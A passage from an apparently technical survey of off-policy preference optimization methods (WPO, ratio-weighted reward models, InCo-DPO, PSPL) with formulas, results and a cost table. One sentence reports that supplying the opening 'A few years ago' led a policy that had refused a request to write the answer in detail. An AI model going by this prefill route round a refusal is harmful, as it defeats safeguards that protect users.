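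$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WPO}} = -\operatorname{mean}\big[w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)\,\log\sigma(M)\big]$$

Here $M$ is the DPO margin, and training treats the weights as constants. Since the probability of a long answer is tiny, Zhou and colleagues use an average per token:

$$w(x,y) = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

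The denominator is the average probability that the policy assigns to the tokens it samples. If the policy chooses evenly among twenty tokens, the numerator and denominator are both 0.05, so each token scores 1 despite its low probability. If the policy is split 95 to 5 between two tokens, the common one scores 1.05 and the rare one 0.06.

The researchers trained two models on existing pairs written by other models, with five runs each. WPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 20.6 to 24.4 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and from 28.2 to 33.8 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Without the denominator, the Mistral model reached 22.0 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that weighted off-policy pairs can still perform worse than on-policy pairs.

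Weights cannot add behaviour that the data set lacks, and they can also suppress the most useful pairs. Suppose each action is a single token and the household robot places the peach 90 per cent of the time, wipes the plate 5 per cent of the time and does something else the other 5 per cent. Placing has a weight of 1.10 and wiping has a weight of 0.06, so a pair that prefers wiping to placing has a weight of only 0.07. A pair that compares two common ways of placing the peach has a weight of about 1.

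One way around this may be to weight pairs by the rejected answer alone. Zhou and colleagues found that this generally worked about as well as weighting by both answers, whereas weighting by the preferred answer alone was usually worse than plain DPO. The rejected answer should therefore be a mistake the policy really makes, but the preferred answer can be something it rarely does. In the peach example, weighting by the rejected action would raise the pair's weight from 0.07 to 1.10.

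*Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) explains that WPO reweights each pair but keeps DPO's margin-based objective, so likelihood displacement can still occur.

### Correcting for the policy that generated the data

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that WPO's weights leave out half of the correction. Suppose the generating policy wrote one answer 10 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent of the time, and the current policy writes each 5 per cent of the time. The first answer appears ten times as often in the data, and WPO gives both the same weight. The correct weights are 0.5 and 5, which make up for the difference. For a pair, the weight is

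$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Ackermann and colleagues apply it to the reward model instead of to DPO. They train a reward model on labelled pairs, then improve the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. After 100,000 training samples, they retrain the reward model on the same pairs with new weights, then continue PPO. Retraining needs no new labels, only the generating policy's probabilities for the stored answers. A reward model can't fit human preferences perfectly everywhere, so the weights prioritize accuracy on the kinds of answers the policy now produces.

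The difficulty is the size of the weights. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the reweighted model's excess loss is at most

$$4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + W C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$, where $N$ is the number of pairs, $W$ the largest possible weight, $C$ the largest possible loss on a pair, and $\mathfrak{R}_N$ a measure of how flexible the reward model is. If both 200-token answers in a pair gain 0.02 per token, the weight is $e^8$, or nearly 3,000. To offset a $W$ that large in the second term, $N$ would have to grow about nine-million-fold.

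In practice, the method raises the weights to the power of 0.001 and uses a variant of the ratio that limits large values. This almost removes the correction, since a ratio of 1.8 per cent becomes a weight of 99.6 per cent. Even so, on a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, the method's summaries beat the reference summaries 73.6 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for ordinary PPO, 47.0 for WPO and 43.7 for DPO. A larger reward model provided both the training labels and the judgements in these comparisons.

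However, the method also changes the reference policy each time it retrains the reward model. In a separate test that ran each version once, PPO scored 59.6 per cent, PPO with the changing reference scored 67.5, and the full method scored 68.6 after two stages and 71.7 after three. Much of the gain therefore came from changing the reference policy rather than from the weights.

### InCo-DPO: a borrowed opening

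In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) have a strong model write the first few tokens of an answer and the policy write the rest. They expect a good opening to lead to a better answer, while most of the text still comes from the policy. They sample the continuation with less randomness than usual to keep it typical of the policy. A reward model then picks the best and worst of five answers to each prompt as a pair.

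The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B-it trained with ordinary DPO, with Qwen2.5-72B as the strong model. Consistency is WPO's weight, averaged over the answers. The last two columns are win rates in per cent on two chat benchmarks.

| Who wrote the answers | Average reward | Consistency | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8 | 54.6 |
| Gemma | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4 | 56.8 |
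| Qwen's opening, continued by Gemma | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9 | 60.8 |
| Qwen's answer, rewritten by Gemma | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4 | 56.9 |

A borrowed opening achieved most of the improvement in reward with almost no loss of consistency. Openings of 2 to 10 tokens worked best. Longer ones lowered consistency and added little reward, then eventually reduced it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also improved, from 48.1 to 50.6 per cent on AlpacaEval 2. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Wang and colleagues tuned the opening's length and the learning rate for it but used published settings for the on-policy baseline.

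The high consistency can be misleading. If the policy would choose the first token of a 200-token answer one time in a thousand, that token lowers the per-token average by only about 3 per cent. Yet the opening can determine what kind of answer follows. When one prompt asked for a specific event, the policy refused to answer on its own, but when the other model supplied the opening "A few years ago", the policy wrote the rest of the answer and described an event in detail.

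The same idea works at a branch point, where a stronger model can choose the first action and the policy can continue from there. If the pair is meant to teach that choice, only one of its trajectories should contain the stronger model's action. If both do, the action becomes part of the shared prefix, and the policy learns what to do after wiping the plate, but not to wipe it.

Combining mixed answers with WPO gave inconsistent results. It raised Gemma's AlpacaEval 2 score from 71.9 to 73.1 per cent, and to 75.7 per cent with rewritten answers. But Llama-3 scored 37.4 per cent with WPO on mixed answers, below the 48.1 per cent it reached with DPO on its own answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that WPO makes Llama-3 forget earlier training, but they did not test this.

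### Combining old preferences with fresh comparisons

Old pairs can also serve as a starting point for choosing new ones. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning, or PSPL, which works as follows:

1. Use the stored trajectories and labels to form a probability distribution over possible reward functions and another over how the environment behaves.
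2. Draw two combinations of reward function and environment from these distributions, and find the best policy for each.
3. Run the two policies in the real environment and ask which trajectory is better.
4. Update both distributions and return to step 2.
5. When the budget runs out, take the most probable reward function and environment and output the best policy for them.

Like Sim-OPRL, PSPL generates new pairs from candidates for the final policy. But it runs those candidates in the real environment, so it does not need Sim-OPRL's pessimism about a learned simulator.

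PSPL makes no assumption about which policy produced the stored trajectories. A Bayesian update depends on how probable the label is for the two trajectories shown, not on how often a policy would produce them. Off-policy pairs therefore need no reweighting, provided that one of the reward functions under consideration is correct. Ackermann and colleagues drop this assumption when they argue for reweighting.

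The analysis bounds the Bayesian simple regret,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi)\big]$$

where $V$ is the expected return, $\pi^*$ the best policy and $\hat\pi$ the one PSPL outputs. The average covers all the environments and reward functions that the learner considered possible at the start, weighted by their initial probability. The bound allows for noisy labels and for old labels from a less competent rater. It limits the shortfall of the final policy on average, but not the cost of poor runs along the way or the shortfall in one particular environment that seemed improbable at first. Maintaining the exact distributions is impractical for large problems, so the method also has an efficient approximation. It outperformed earlier methods on simulated tasks and image generation, but those results do not test the bound itself.

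### What the reference policy controls

The reference policy in DPO limits how far the policy moves during training but doesn't determine where the pairs come from. If another model generated the pairs, a large $\beta$ keeps the policy near the reference but doesn't make the pairs any more like the policy's own behaviour. Online DPO can generate every pair with the current policy and still measure how far that policy has moved from a reference frozen at the start.

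When the reference policy generated the pairs, as it often did, a policy that stays close to the reference also stays close to the pairs, so the two are easy to confuse. SafeBranch instead uses a supervised warm-up to move the policy towards the pairs, then freezes it as the reference.

Updating the reference lets the policy move further. If the score $r$ stays the same and each round finds the best policy for its objective, then after $k$ rounds

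$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{k\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Three rounds with an updated reference are thus equivalent to one round with a third of the original $\beta$. Updating the reference can help when the original penalty was too strong, as in Ackermann and colleagues' experiment. They also tried weakening the penalty in ordinary PPO, which improved the results but did not match their full method.

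A fixed reference is not always safer. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, keeping the original reference during online DPO made answer length collapse, and the reward on validation problems fell with it, even though the pairs were on-policy throughout.

### Costs and remaining bias

| Method | Extra rollouts | Extra labels | Remaining bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online or semi-online DPO | New answers or continuations for every update | One for each new pair | Pairs lack behaviour the policy never tries, and variety can shrink |
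| DUO | None beyond the agent's ordinary training runs | None beyond the label budget, and sometimes fewer | Pairs come only from stored runs, and the selection favours decisive moments |
| WPO | None | None | Weights ignore the generating policy and can suppress rare good actions |
| Reward model with ratio weights | None for the reward model | None | Flattened weights correct very little of the shift |
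| InCo-DPO | Several continuations per prompt, plus short openings from a stronger model | A reward-model score for each answer | Answers can depend on openings the policy would rarely choose |
| PSPL | Two runs for each new question | One for each new question | Results depend on the initial assumptions about rewards, the environment and the rater |
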